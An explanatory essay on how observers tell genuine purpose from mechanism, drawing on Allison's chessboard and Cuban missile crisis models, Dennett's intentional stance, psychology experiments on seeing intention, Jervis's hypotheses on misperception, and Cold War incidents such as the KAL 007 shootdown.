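# Purpose or Process: Intentional and Mechanical Explanations of Goal-Like Behaviour

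## What it means to explain behaviour by a purpose

Explaining behaviour by a purpose, or purposive explanation, means claiming that an actor did something because it served a goal the actor held. People explain the behaviour of governments, firms, crowds and machines this way, as well as that of individual people. A mechanical explanation accounts for the same behaviour without citing any goal that the actor as a whole held. Choosing between the two is a practical problem because behaviour can look planned when it isn't.

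In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) imagined an observer watching a chess game on a screen that shows the moves but not who or what is making them. The observer will naturally assume a single player with a plan for winning, but might begin to doubt this after several games. Suppose the king's rook, its bishop and their pawns attack repeatedly in the same fixed way, and then another set of pieces takes its turn. That would suggest a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by standing procedure. Or suppose a black rook's move helps to lose a black knight without benefiting Black as a team, but makes the rook the main guardian of the "palace" on its side of the board. The observer might then suspect several players with separate goals, who share control of the pieces and bargain over each move.

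Allison was writing about the crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. He complained that most people who explain such events treat a nation as a single player, or unitary actor. This means a group that chooses as one, with one set of goals, one list of perceived options and one estimate of what each option would bring. They then reason backwards from act to goal, assuming that if a nation did something, it must have had some goal that the act served best.

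Assuming that a government's policies are the choices of one consistent actor can create puzzles as well as solve them. In 1967 the *New York Times* wondered what the Soviet Union was trying to achieve, since it was paying for an expensive anti-missile system while apparently seeking better relations with Washington. The American president called it a paradox. Allison points out that the question arises only for someone who already makes this assumption. If different organisations produced the two policies, they may have no common objective.

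None of this makes the assumption foolish. Allison himself thought it fruitful for many purposes, and careful analysts can be quite strict with it. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two specialists on the Soviet Union, tested one possible Soviet motive after another against the details of the Cuban deployment. They rejected the idea that Moscow was only probing American intentions, because the Soviets were installing intermediate-range missiles, which were costlier and easier to spot, alongside the medium-range ones. That is good detective work. But it compares goals only with other goals, and the possibility that no single goal lay behind the deployment never enters the contest. (Allison's own alternatives have had a rough time too: Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, concluded that all three of his models needed substantial reformulation. The chessboard survives that,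 since it needs only the possibility of several hands on the pieces.)

### Purposes inside mechanisms

It would be neat if purposive and mechanical explanation were simple opposites, but purposes turn up inside mechanisms all the time.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) considers a heater that has been changed so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat would not adapt, and would keep switching the machine on whenever the room got cold, making the room colder. If its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat alone therefore fails the paper's test for having a goal, but the thermostat and its designers together pass. Many office procedures are similar, in that a clerk can fill in a form without knowing why someone introduced it.

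Purposes can also belong to the parts of an actor rather than to the actor as a whole. Allison writes of governments that "action does not presuppose intention", because officials with different intentions each contribute to an outcome that none of them would have chosen. An explanation of a ministry's conduct can therefore include ambitious, calculating people and still be mechanical, as long as it doesn't attribute a goal to the ministry itself.

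Any suspicious pattern raises the question of whether the actor as a whole held the goal it suggests. Finding a related purpose does not answer that question.

### Dennett's three stances

Philosophers came to the same problem by asking how people predict what a complicated thing will do. In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) considered a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. He distinguished three strategies for predicting it, which he called stances.

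From the physical stance, the player works out a chess computer's move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. The physical stance is still the right one for breakdowns, because even someone who knows nothing about chess can predict that an unplugged computer will not reply.

From the design stance, the player ignores the physics and assumes that every part will work as designed. Someone who knows the program can predict the move by following its instructions. People constantly take this stance toward simpler things. Dennett (1981) observes in *True Believers* that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock is broken or filled with liquid helium.

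In the intentional stance, the player treats the computer as a rational agent, assigns it goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and information (the position on the board), works out the best move given the rules, and predicts that the computer will make it. This is riskier than the design stance because it assumes both that the machine works and that its designers built it to play well. A flaw in the program will spoil the prediction even when nothing has broken. Yet Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict in any other way, so a player who refused to take the intentional stance would lose.

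One can take all three stances toward a thermostat too. A physicist could describe how its materials respond to heat, and an engineer could state the rule that it switches the boiler on below a set temperature. Or one can say that it "wants" the room at 65 degrees and "believes" the room is colder than that. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, note that the rule and the goal are about equally simple to state, which makes the thermostat a borderline case between the two descriptions. They contrast it with a program that plays a board game well, such as the network that chose moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. A mechanical description of that network would consist mostly of a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while its goal fits in one short sentence.

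The design stance does not fit neatly into either purposive or mechanical explanation. It relies on functions, and Dennett concedes that functions are relative to purposes. But the purpose need not belong to the thing being explained. An engineer who says that the thermostat switches the boiler on because its makers built it to do so is citing the makers' goal, not a goal of the thermostat, so this still counts as a mechanical explanation of the thermostat.

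### Whether the goal is really there

Many people find all this too permissive. They hold that whether a system has a goal doesn't depend on what an observer finds convenient, and that saying "it behaves as if it had a goal" describes the speaker rather than the system. Realists, in Dennett's comparison, think of having a belief as like having a virus. They take it to be a fact about what is inside a person, which outsiders can guess at and a good enough science of the brain could confirm.

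The objection has force because the intentional stance can be made to fit almost anything. In Dennett's own extreme example, the lectern in a lecture hall is treated as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern behaves exactly as such an agent would. The philosopher Robert Nozick supported the objection by imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from the physics of particles. They no more need beliefs and desires to predict people than an engineer needs them to predict a thermostat. If having goals depends on how useful it is to attribute them, human beings would seem to have goals for one another but not for the Martians.

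Dennett's reply is that taking up the stance is optional but whether it works is an objective fact. It does not work for the lectern in any interesting sense. Everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, and tailored its desires to fit, so the attribution bought no new predictions. As for the Martians, they could forecast each finger movement of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. What they would miss is that countless other movements, by countless other people, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. That regularity exists whether or not a Martian takes an interest in it. (Dennett, in *Real Patterns*, later compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract and which most people are still happy to call real.)

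Dennett calls the result a milder sort of realism. On this view, when someone is self-deceived or badly confused, there may be no fact about exactly what that person wants, and two different readings may do equally well. There is also "no magic moment" on the way from a thermostat to a person at which real goals first appear. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to satisfy the realist intuitions it was meant to satisfy, and a committed realist will probably agree.

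In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposes what he calls the unity condition, under which an observer may explain behaviour by a goal only if the goal ties together episodes that no single mechanical account covers. For example, a sea creature might wave its tentacles and draw them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. One stimulus and one response cover everything it does to get food, so explaining its behaviour by what it wants adds nothing. Another animal might get food in many different ways, in response to many different cues. The common feature of its movements is that they tend to bring it food, and an observer who sees this can make predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow". Thermostats fail the unity condition, which would explain why so many people are reluctant to attribute beliefs to them.

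This seems a better guide than the argument over realism because it gives a reason to reject a goal as an explanation even when the goal fits the behaviour. If an observer at Allison's screen can explain all of the rook's attacks by one fixed sequence, the observer doesn't need to assume that a strategist is behind them.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) stresses that there is usually more than one reasonable way to treat a system as if it were an agent, and notes similarities between the old dispute over thermostats and current arguments over language models. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), considers only outward behaviour and questions whether the kinds of algorithm proposed so far can, even in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents. If that doubt is sound, a record of what a system did will sometimes not be enough to tell whether it is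 an agent, and the observer will have to look at how it came about or what it does under new conditions.

### What else can look like a plan

Apparent purpose has several other common sources. An accident is an event that nobody chose to bring about, and a blunder is a deliberate act that misfires because of a mistake. Either can happen to suit somebody, just as a rock of the right size can happen to block a pipe. An unintended consequence is a result of deliberate acts that none of the actors aimed at. A routine is a procedure set in advance and run when something triggers it. Routines are the core of Allison's second model, in which government conduct is the output of organisations following their standing procedures. A semi-independent body is a part of a larger organisation that acts largely on its own priorities and information. The separate moves of several such bodies can add up to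 something that resembles a strategy, as can the bargains among leading figures that Allison's third model describes.

### What happens when circumstances change

Explanations by goal and by mechanism can predict exactly the same behaviour while conditions stay the same, but their predictions differ when conditions change. Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit will probably change it if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock in the pipe will not adjust if the pipe gets wider.

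In a small example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. Heading right therefore gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese goes right, but so does a mouse with no goal and a fixed habit of going right, and an observer could not tell the two apart. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1, the two figures swap. The mouse that wants cheese then starts going left, while the mouse with the fixed habit keeps going right and gets the cheese with probability 0.30 instead of 0.70.

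In the paper's example, the mouse has to know about the change, because even an actor with a real goal will carry on as before if its information is out of date. So a failure to adapt counts against a goal only if the actor knew about the change.

Whether we explain a government's behaviour by purpose or by process can decide a policy. In August 1968, Allison asked when North Vietnam would surrender. If North Vietnam is a unitary actor, it will surrender when it sees that it is losing more than it can gain by fighting, and bombing hastens surrender by increasing its losses. Allison doubted this. In all five surrenders he had examined, the nation gave up only after that point. Five cases is thin evidence, but he also had an explanation for the delay. Military organisations misjudge and underreport their losses, and leaders whose careers are tied to a war rarely conclude that it is not worth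 fighting. He expected surrender to come when power in Hanoi shifted towards people who already thought the war was futile. Bombing might speed up or delay that shift, depending on whom it strengthened. North Vietnam never surrendered, so neither forecast was properly tested.

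## How observers come to see a plan

The argument over bombing depended on how outsiders interpreted Hanoi's behaviour, and outsiders have little evidence. They see some acts and results, think of a few possible explanations, and settle on the one that seems to fit best. Each of these steps can favour a plan over other explanations. Psychologists have tried to measure this bias in ordinary people, using much simpler material than a war.

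### People in moving shapes

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, complained that research on how people read one another had shown participants faces without the situation. They instead made a film that showed a situation but no faces, by moving cardboard shapes little by little across a lit glass plate and photographing each position. In the film, which lasts about two and a half minutes, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, and in and out of it through a section that opens like a door.

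They asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, nearly always people (two chose birds), and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man is expecting a girl, who turns up with another man. The two men fight, the girl hides in a room, the couple escape, and the first man smashes the walls in a rage. The one woman who used almost entirely geometric terms still called the large triangle "he" towards the end.

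Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36, to treat the shapes as persons, so the fact that they did proves nothing. But their accounts largely agreed. Thirty-five used words like "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle, and 33 thought the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. A third group, of 44, had the same instruction but saw the film backwards, and their accounts varied much more. One described Man struggling with Fate, another a prisoner escaping an executioner, another two parents quarrelling over a child. This suggests that viewers of the original film were not simply making things up, and that something in the movements led them to the same story.

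Some of the cues are very simple. When the large triangle moved up to the small one and stopped on contact, just as the small one started to move, viewers saw the large triangle hit the small one. When the film ran in reverse, they saw the small triangle hit the large one. But in both directions, viewers saw the shapes moving the door and never the door pushing the shapes, probably because the shapes also moved on their own and the door did not.

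Motives take more guesswork because, as Heider and Simmel write, "We cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves." A disc that enters a house may be hiding or looking for something, or another shape may have forced it in. Viewers used the surrounding events to decide. The disc went in during a fight, so most of them said it was hiding. The large triangle went in next, and they said it was after the disc, apparently because a chase followed. Seeing a chase also depends on context. A dog running behind a rabbit is chasing it, but a small rabbit running behind a big one is only following. In the reversed film, the small triangle and the disc moved behind the large triangle. Four viewers saw the pair chasing it and five saw it leading them, depending on the character they attributed to the large triangle.

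Once a viewer has decided that the large triangle is a bully, they see later ambiguous movements as further examples of bullying. This can make the viewer's story feel better supported than it is.

Still, observers have good reason to see a plan, because a motive makes sense of a series of movements. Heider and Simmel compare this to looking out of a train window, where the changing views make sense only by reference to distant objects. Bennett similarly accepts a goal when it ties together episodes that no single mechanical account covers.

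The experiment had no wrong answers, and Heider and Simmel did not ask the women whether they believed that a triangle could be angry. The people moving the cardboard also had a real purpose, and their list of scenes includes "T and t fight, T wins". A lot of later work rests on this one film. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* notes that researchers have cited the original study more than 3,000 times, and that many kept using the same black-and-white video.

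### Acts that could be accidents

Observers know that people are involved in what governments do, but may doubt whether those people intended the result. Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, proposed that people at first assume every human action is intentional, and need extra mental effort to conclude that it wasn't.

*Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action* (Eisenkoeck, 2019) summarises earlier work by Malle and Knobe on what people mean by an intentional act. The actor must want the outcome, believe that the act will bring it about, decide to do it, have the skill, and be aware of doing it. Someone who reads only "He set the house on fire" knows none of this and has to assume it.

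Rosset gave people sentences of this kind and asked whether each act was more likely done on purpose or by accident. Half the participants had 2.4 seconds to answer, and the rest had 5. For acts that are usually accidents, such as breaking a vase, the hurried group answered "on purpose" 22% of the time and the unhurried group 15%. For acts that are usually deliberate, the figures were 66% and 69%, which she did not count as a difference.

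Rosset's evidence that people assume intention by default is the seven-point gap. But even in a rush, people judged only 22% of typical accidents to be intentional. If they began by assuming intention, they usually corrected the assumption within 2.4 seconds.

Guessing could also produce figures like these. If haste made people answer a fifth of the ambiguous sentences at random, the 15% would rise to 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 50 = 22%, and the 69% would fall to about 65%, close to the 66% that Rosset found. But hurried participants still judged 98% of the plainly deliberate acts correctly, so the guessing would have to be limited to the harder sentences.

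Rosset's other two studies did not depend on time pressure. In one, people described the scene a sentence brought to mind, without being reminded that it might be an accident, and they described more deliberate acts, even for the broken vase. In the other, people sorted 12 sentences either by whether the act was intentional or by whether it was pleasant. Those who sorted by intention later remembered more of the unintentional acts. Rosset took this to mean that they had thought harder about those acts, though looking out for accidents might also make them easier to remember.

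Attempts to replicate the time-pressure result have had mixed results. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones*, found that time pressure did not make participants more likely to call ambiguous acts intentional. Participants were also faster and more consistent with unintentional acts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that calling an act accidental takes effort. Eisenkoeck counts this as a partial replication because the effect appeared when the two kinds of ambiguous sentence were pooled.

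Eisenkoeck then ran a larger version online with 294 people and did find more "on purpose" answers under time pressure for the typical accidents. She excluded more of the hurried participants for missing too many questions, which left 129 hurried and 165 unhurried participants. She also tested other predictions of Rosset's theory, such as that a load on working memory would make people see more intention, but only the time-pressure result supported the theory.

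Rosset worried that the wording might be responsible, since "She broke the vase" already sounds like something a person did. Moore and Pope (2014) therefore used video. Viewers saw a hand with one finger strapped to a key, and had to say whether the person had pressed the key or a hidden pulley had pulled the finger down. All 24 clips showed the same finger being pulled down by the pulley, but viewers answered "intentional" 64.2% of the time.

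That rules out the wording as an explanation, but it may not show a bias. Outside a laboratory, fingers that go down on keys are nearly always pressing them, so a viewer who relied on that experience would be wrong here but usually right elsewhere.

People are probably somewhat more likely to see intention when they judge in haste. The stronger claim, that they begin by taking everything as intentional, looks doubtful. Eisenkoeck describes a popular evolutionary argument for a bias towards seeing intention: missing a hidden predator is more dangerous than imagining one. This is plausible, but it is consistent with either a large or a small bias.

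### From broken vases to conspiracies

If some people are more inclined than others to see intention, they might also find conspiracy theories more believable, since these put events down to somebody's plan and rarely to chance. Brotherton and French (2015) tested this in *Intention Seekers*, mostly on psychology students.

Students read the 12 of Rosset's sentences that had divided people most, such as "She kicked the dog". They wrote down the scene that each one brought to mind, then marked it as deliberate or accidental. Afterwards they rated 15 general conspiracy claims, for example that someone is suppressing new technology that would harm current industry.

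Among the 86 students with usable answers, those who saw more deliberate acts also agreed more with the conspiracy claims, but the correlation was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. A further study of 86 native English speakers found a similarly weak link, with a standardised regression coefficient of 0.19. Neither study can show which way the influence runs. As Brotherton and French point out, believing that conspiracies run the world could make someone think a dog was kicked deliberately.

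They also measured how readily people credit animals and objects with human feelings, which predicted conspiracy belief much better (coefficient 0.62). This measure had no significant correlation with seeing ambiguous human acts as deliberate (−0.10), although they had expected both to be part of the same tendency. Finding a mind in a thing, as with the angry triangle, and finding a purpose in a person's act, as with the broken vase, may therefore be separate habits.

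Belief in conspiracy theories is at most weakly related to a general tendency to see intentions. Neuroscience News' *Conspiracy or Coincidence* describes three studies that found no link between conspiracy belief and seeing intention or design in strings of letters. Brotherton (2013), in a doctoral thesis, had already called the evidence for a link mixed.

### Working backwards from acts to goals

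None of this yet explains how an observer chooses one goal over another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, suggested that observers run planning in reverse. A planner starts from a goal and works out what to do. An observer starts from what someone did and asks which goal would have made it a sensible thing to do. In symbols:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

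The prior, P(goal), is how probable the goal seemed before the observer saw the actions. The likelihood, P(actions | goal), is how probable these actions would be if the actor had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for every goal under consideration, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

The likelihood comes from assuming that the actor is roughly rational, so that an action is more probable the better it serves the goal. A common formula makes the probability of each available action proportional to e^(βv), where v is how well the action serves the goal and β is how reliably the actor picks good actions. If β is 0, the actor chooses at random and an observer can learn nothing about its goal from its actions. If β is 1, an action that is one unit better than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and if β is 3, it is about 20 times as likely.

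Suppose the disc in Heider and Simmel's film is either hiding or fetching something, and a viewer at first gives each a probability of 0.5. The disc would enter the house during the fight with probability 0.6 if it were hiding and 0.2 if it were fetching something. Multiplying each of these by 0.5 gives 0.30 for hiding and 0.10 for fetching, which add up to 0.40. After the viewer sees the disc enter, the probability is therefore 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 for hiding and 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 for fetching.

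A viewer who first thought fetching was three times as likely as hiding would end up undecided, because 0.75 × 0.2 for fetching and 0.25 × 0.6 for hiding both equal 0.15. Two people who reason equally well can therefore watch the same thing and disagree because they started with different expectations.

Such starting points can come from almost anywhere. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) remarks that the dark streets on the way home from the cinema look different after a spy film than after a comedy. He also describes an experiment where advanced students of police administration saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. Reputation works in a similar way. For at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War, most European statesmen thought Bismarck was planning further aggression, when his main goal was to keep things as they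 were. What he did to preserve peace looked much like his earlier preparations for war.

The calculation can't show when every goal on the list fits badly, which matters more here than the choice of prior. If both goals explained the disc's behaviour ten times worse, with likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.02, hiding would still come out at 0.75. The scaling step makes the probabilities add up to 1, so if every explanation on the list is a goal, some goal will come out as the most probable. The observer would need to compare the goals with a no-goal model to notice the poor fit. Horelick and Rush were in this position because the explanations they tested were all Soviet motives.

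Allowing for mistakes can make this worse. Even a competent actor sometimes makes them, so an act that works against the supposed goal makes that goal less likely but doesn't rule it out. An observer attached to a theory can dismiss quite a few facts that don't fit it as mistakes by the actor.

### Reading a government from outside

Jervis proposed a set of hypotheses about how states misread one another. The ninth is that actors see the behaviour of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is", and underestimate how much of that behaviour comes from internal bargaining, misunderstandings or subordinates who ignore instructions.

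Jervis explains this by noting that outsiders rarely know how another state makes its policies. They see only the finished product, and inventing a rational reason for it is simpler than reconstructing the process, even though they know such a reason would not explain their own government's policies. Jervis notes the same pattern in labour disputes, where each side is apt to believe wrongly that the other takes its orders from headquarters. In the House of Representatives, both Democrats and Republicans tended to see the other party as more disciplined. He adds that Soviet leaders seemed to hold an extreme version of the belief, in which nothing is accidental.

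Outsiders also hear from only part of a government. In 1918 the Allies wrongly thought Japan was ready to act in Siberia without American consent. Their ambassadors had been talking mostly to the foreign minister, Motono, one of the minority of Japanese who favoured doing so.

Harm makes observers even more inclined to infer a plan. Jervis suggests that when one side's action injures or threatens the other, the injured side tends to believe that this was its purpose. An observer who does this infers the goal from the result alone, without considering how likely that result would be under each explanation.

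In Jervis's Samoan case, Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over the islands in the late 1880s while their agents on the spot behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so each became more suspicious of the other. Either hostile orders from the other capital or agents acting on their own would have explained the provocations well, but neither government seems to have given the second possibility enough weight.

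The case doesn't quite fit Jervis's explanation, though. Unfamiliarity with foreign procedures might explain why Washington misjudged the Germans, but not why it misjudged its own agents. Perhaps distance from events matters as much as nationality, and officials in a capital can misread their own representatives much as a foreigner would.

Jervis's fourteenth hypothesis is that actors overlook how often the evidence for their theory would support another one equally well. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships heading towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and they took the course as confirmation. But ships invading Norway would have followed the same route at first, and the Germans did invade.

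The formula shows the mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the British thought a breakout nine times as probable as an invasion, and that the ships would take this course with probability 0.8 in either case. The two products are 0.9 × 0.8 and 0.1 × 0.8, and after scaling the breakout is still at 0.9, so the sighting should not have changed their confidence. The mistake was to treat a fact common to both plans as support for one of them. The same mistake can happen when one explanation is a plan and the other is a routine.

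Evidence helps observers choose between explanations only when it fits one better than another. Jervis says that as long as Hitler demanded only ethnically German areas, his demands fit both unlimited ambition and a wish just to unite all Germans. The takeover of Czechoslovakia did not fit the second explanation, and it convinced the appeasers that they had to stop him.

Jervis illustrates these hypotheses with cases that he chose because they fit, and he does not count how often governments overestimate coordination, underestimate it or get it right. He draws on experiments, but mostly to support the broader claim that people see what they expect to see. He also warns that states are not individuals, so anyone applying psychology to organisations must do so with great care.

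Twenty years later, in *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) gave some reasons why counting would be difficult. Scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations, so they know little about how accurately states perceive each other in peaceful times. A state's real intentions may be impossible to establish even when all the records are open. And a statesman who thinks another country is probably aggressive has not necessarily judged badly if it turns out to be peaceful, because "probably" allows for exceptions.

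The experiments on shapes, sentences and fingers support the ninth hypothesis only indirectly. Their participants were students and online volunteers judging single figures or single acts. Jervis is writing about officials judging whole organisations, who have advisers, time to think and sometimes a reason to be suspicious, since trusting a hostile state can be dangerous. To test the hypothesis directly, an experimenter would control how a group worked, show people its output, and check whether they saw more coordination than there was.

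Being right about a plan also doesn't show that someone reasoned well. Churchill was right about Hitler and Chamberlain was wrong, but Jervis thinks they handled the evidence in much the same way, each fitting every ambiguous report to what he already believed.

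## Accidents, blunders and unintended consequences

Churchill and Chamberlain were arguing about Hitler's deliberate actions. Governments also have to interpret events that began as mistakes, and when tensions are high they can take a mistake for an intentional signal.

Any long run of risky operations will probably include an error. Most errors happen on quiet days and get little attention abroad, but one that happens during a crisis seems too well timed to be chance. If one flight in 200 goes astray (an invented figure), 30 flights in a tense month have about a 14% chance of including at least one stray. An observer who thinks only about the flight that went astray will have the 1 in 200 in mind, and may rule out an accident too quickly.

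### Three errors that looked like signals

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane entered Soviet airspace over eastern Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes fears in Washington that Moscow would see the flight as final preparation for a strike. The next day, Khrushchev asked Kennedy in a letter whether it was a provocation. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes his remark that an intruding plane "could be easily taken for a nuclear bomber".

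In fact the pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, was lost. The National Security Archive (2008) published documents on the flight that the journalist Michael Dobbs had found. Maultsby had left Alaska for the North Pole to collect air samples, which the United States used to monitor Soviet nuclear tests. On the way, the northern lights dazzled him and he had trouble taking bearings from the stars. American listeners could follow him by intercepting Soviet air-defence traffic, but they couldn't tell him what they knew because this ability was secret. Instead, navigators told him to turn left until he saw Orion's Belt off his right wingtip. He ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska.

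Nobody in Washington meant the flight as a signal. Maultsby's own commander didn't know he had gone to the Pole, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, didn't learn that the plane was missing until more than an hour and a half after it crossed the border. But American forces were on high alert, so the two fighters that went up to escort Maultsby home carried nuclear missiles. To Moscow, a spy plane followed by nuclear-armed fighters might have looked like a coordinated plan.

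The intent is hardly in dispute here, but the technical cause is less certain. In its first report, the Pentagon blamed a gyroscope. By 2008 the Air Force had still not published its investigation, and its official history of Maultsby's unit called the flight "100 per cent successful".

In the second case, on 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul via Anchorage, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet officers had assumed it was an RC-135, an American reconnaissance plane. An RC-135 had been flying off Kamchatka that night, close enough to cause the confusion.

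The officers interpreted the airliner's behaviour in line with that assumption. A 1993 investigation by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, found that they mistook a climb from 33,000 to 35,000 feet, made under the direction of Tokyo air traffic control, for an evasive manoeuvre. Nine minutes before the attack, according to ICAO's reconstruction, one officer said that the plane might be carrying passengers and was told that it could not be a passenger plane if it had no lights. *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013) recounts that the fighter pilot, Gennadiy Osipovich, had seen the plane's lights blinking.

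Washington inferred a different plan. On 4 September President Reagan told congressional leaders that he had "definite proof" that the Soviets had intentionally shot down a civilian plane. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet* describes State Department letters that later showed American intelligence had concluded by 2 September that, for most or all of the flight, the Soviets thought they were chasing a reconnaissance plane. It is unknown whether Reagan had seen that conclusion.

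Moscow, in turn, inferred that the flight was a planned American intelligence operation. *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (1992), a compilation of Soviet documents, includes government statements making this claim. Moscow noted that the plane had passed over military bases, and argued that Washington had started a hostile campaign so quickly that it must have had a script ready. But a lost airliner could also pass over bases, and a government can exploit a disaster it didn't plan. Jervis found the same mistake in the British interpretation of the German ships in 1940.

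The flight recorders, which Russia released after the Soviet Union collapsed, supported a simpler explanation. The autopilot could hold a fixed compass heading or follow preset points to Seoul, but the second mode took over only if the plane was within 7.5 nautical miles of the planned route. ICAO concluded that the crew had either left the autopilot in the first mode or selected the second when the plane was already too far from the route. They didn't notice, and the plane held one magnetic heading for about five hours. Other crews had made similar mistakes more than a dozen times.

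That heading is strong evidence against a spying mission, just as always going right showed that the mouse in the earlier example was following a fixed pattern. A pilot with something to photograph or someone to avoid would probably have turned at some point. The cockpit recording also has the crew chatting casually while the fighters closed in.

The shooting itself was a blunder rather than an accident, since Soviet officers deliberately destroyed a target that they had misidentified. It is still uncertain how far they believed their own identification. ICAO found that they had not tried exhaustively to identify the plane, even though some doubt apparently remained. William Casey, the director of the CIA (1986), wrote to a senator that nobody would ever know precisely what the pilot and his controller were thinking. He thought that debate misplaced and blamed a policy of shooting first.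 He noted that the Soviets had fired on another lost Korean airliner in 1978, and claimed that they had known what it was. If he was right, identifying flight 007 correctly might not have saved it.

The third case is the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early February 2023, just before the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, was due in Beijing. Blinken cancelled the trip. He told the senior Chinese diplomat Wang Yi that China's "decision to take this action on the eve of my visit" had damaged the talks, according to PBS's *China says balloon spotted over U.S. for meteorological research*. China said that a weather airship had blown off course, and the Pentagon rejected this. General Glen VanHerck, who commanded North American air defence, said on 6 February that he thought the path was "purposely built" to use the winds. (The transcript is in Erickson's *Gen. Glen VanHerck,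 Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (2023).)

The official view began to shift within two weeks, when an American official said the balloon had probably been meant for Guam and Hawaii, according to Michigan Public's *Militaries have sought to use spy balloons for centuries* (2023). In September General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, told CBS News for *The bizarre secret behind China's spy balloon* (2023) that the balloon's motor could not push it against the winds at that height. Technical experts had found that its sensors were never switched on over the continental United States, and the intelligence agencies were highly confident that it had collected nothing.

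Milley still called it a spy balloon. Blinken's complaint had not separated the programme, which China certainly meant to run, from the route and date, which it may not have chosen. USIP's *Beijing and the Balloon* points out that Beijing seemed eager for the visit, which makes a deliberate provocation odd. It considers whether someone in the Chinese military wanted to sabotage relations, but finds error the most plausible explanation. That explanation doesn't fit easily with the Pentagon's statement at the time that operators were steering the balloon across the country, or with the fact that other Chinese balloons had reached the United States before. Perhaps the wind brought this one there and the operators then made little effort to get it out.

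### Results that nobody aimed at

In these cases an investigator can at least look for one switch or one order. Investigation is harder when thousands of people each do what they intend and together produce a result that none of them considered.

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1936) proposed five sources of unintended consequences. The simplest is ignorance. Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane, but they knew too little about either animal, and the toads spread without controlling the beetles. Another source is error, which for Merton often means relying on a habit that used to work. For example, an American in London may look left before stepping off the kerb, as they would at home, although the nearest traffic comes from the right.

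Merton's third source is the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the immediate result so much that they don't consider what else will follow. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic just in case, thinking about the patient in the room, may be helping resistant bacteria to spread. Basic values can have a similar effect, because someone who regards an act as a duty may not consider its consequences at all. Merton's example, taken from Max Weber, is that Protestants who worked hard and spent little out of religious duty became rich, and their wealth then undermined their self-denial.

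The last source of unintended consequences is prediction. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer as wealth became more concentrated. Merton argued that socialist preaching based on this prediction helped workers to organise, which slowed the process Marx had described.

Merton also warned that evidence of intention can be unreliable, because people often claim afterwards to have intended what happened. He compared them to a rider who falls off a horse and says he was simply dismounting. A leader's claim that a lucky result was planned deserves as much suspicion as a claim that a bad result was an accident.

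### Invisible hands and hidden hands

Unplanned results can also be orderly and useful, which makes them look even more like somebody's design. In 1767 the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble on institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Two centuries later the economist Friedrich Hayek used a version of this phrase as the title of an essay. His best-known example is the price of tin. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises, and people all over the world use less tin as if someone had told them to economise, though most never learn why the price rose.

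In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick called this kind of account an invisible-hand explanation. It shows how something that looks designed could arise without anyone intending it. He also described the opposite, a hidden-hand explanation, which shows that somebody planned what looks like a set of unconnected facts. An observer can err by inventing a planner or by missing a real one.

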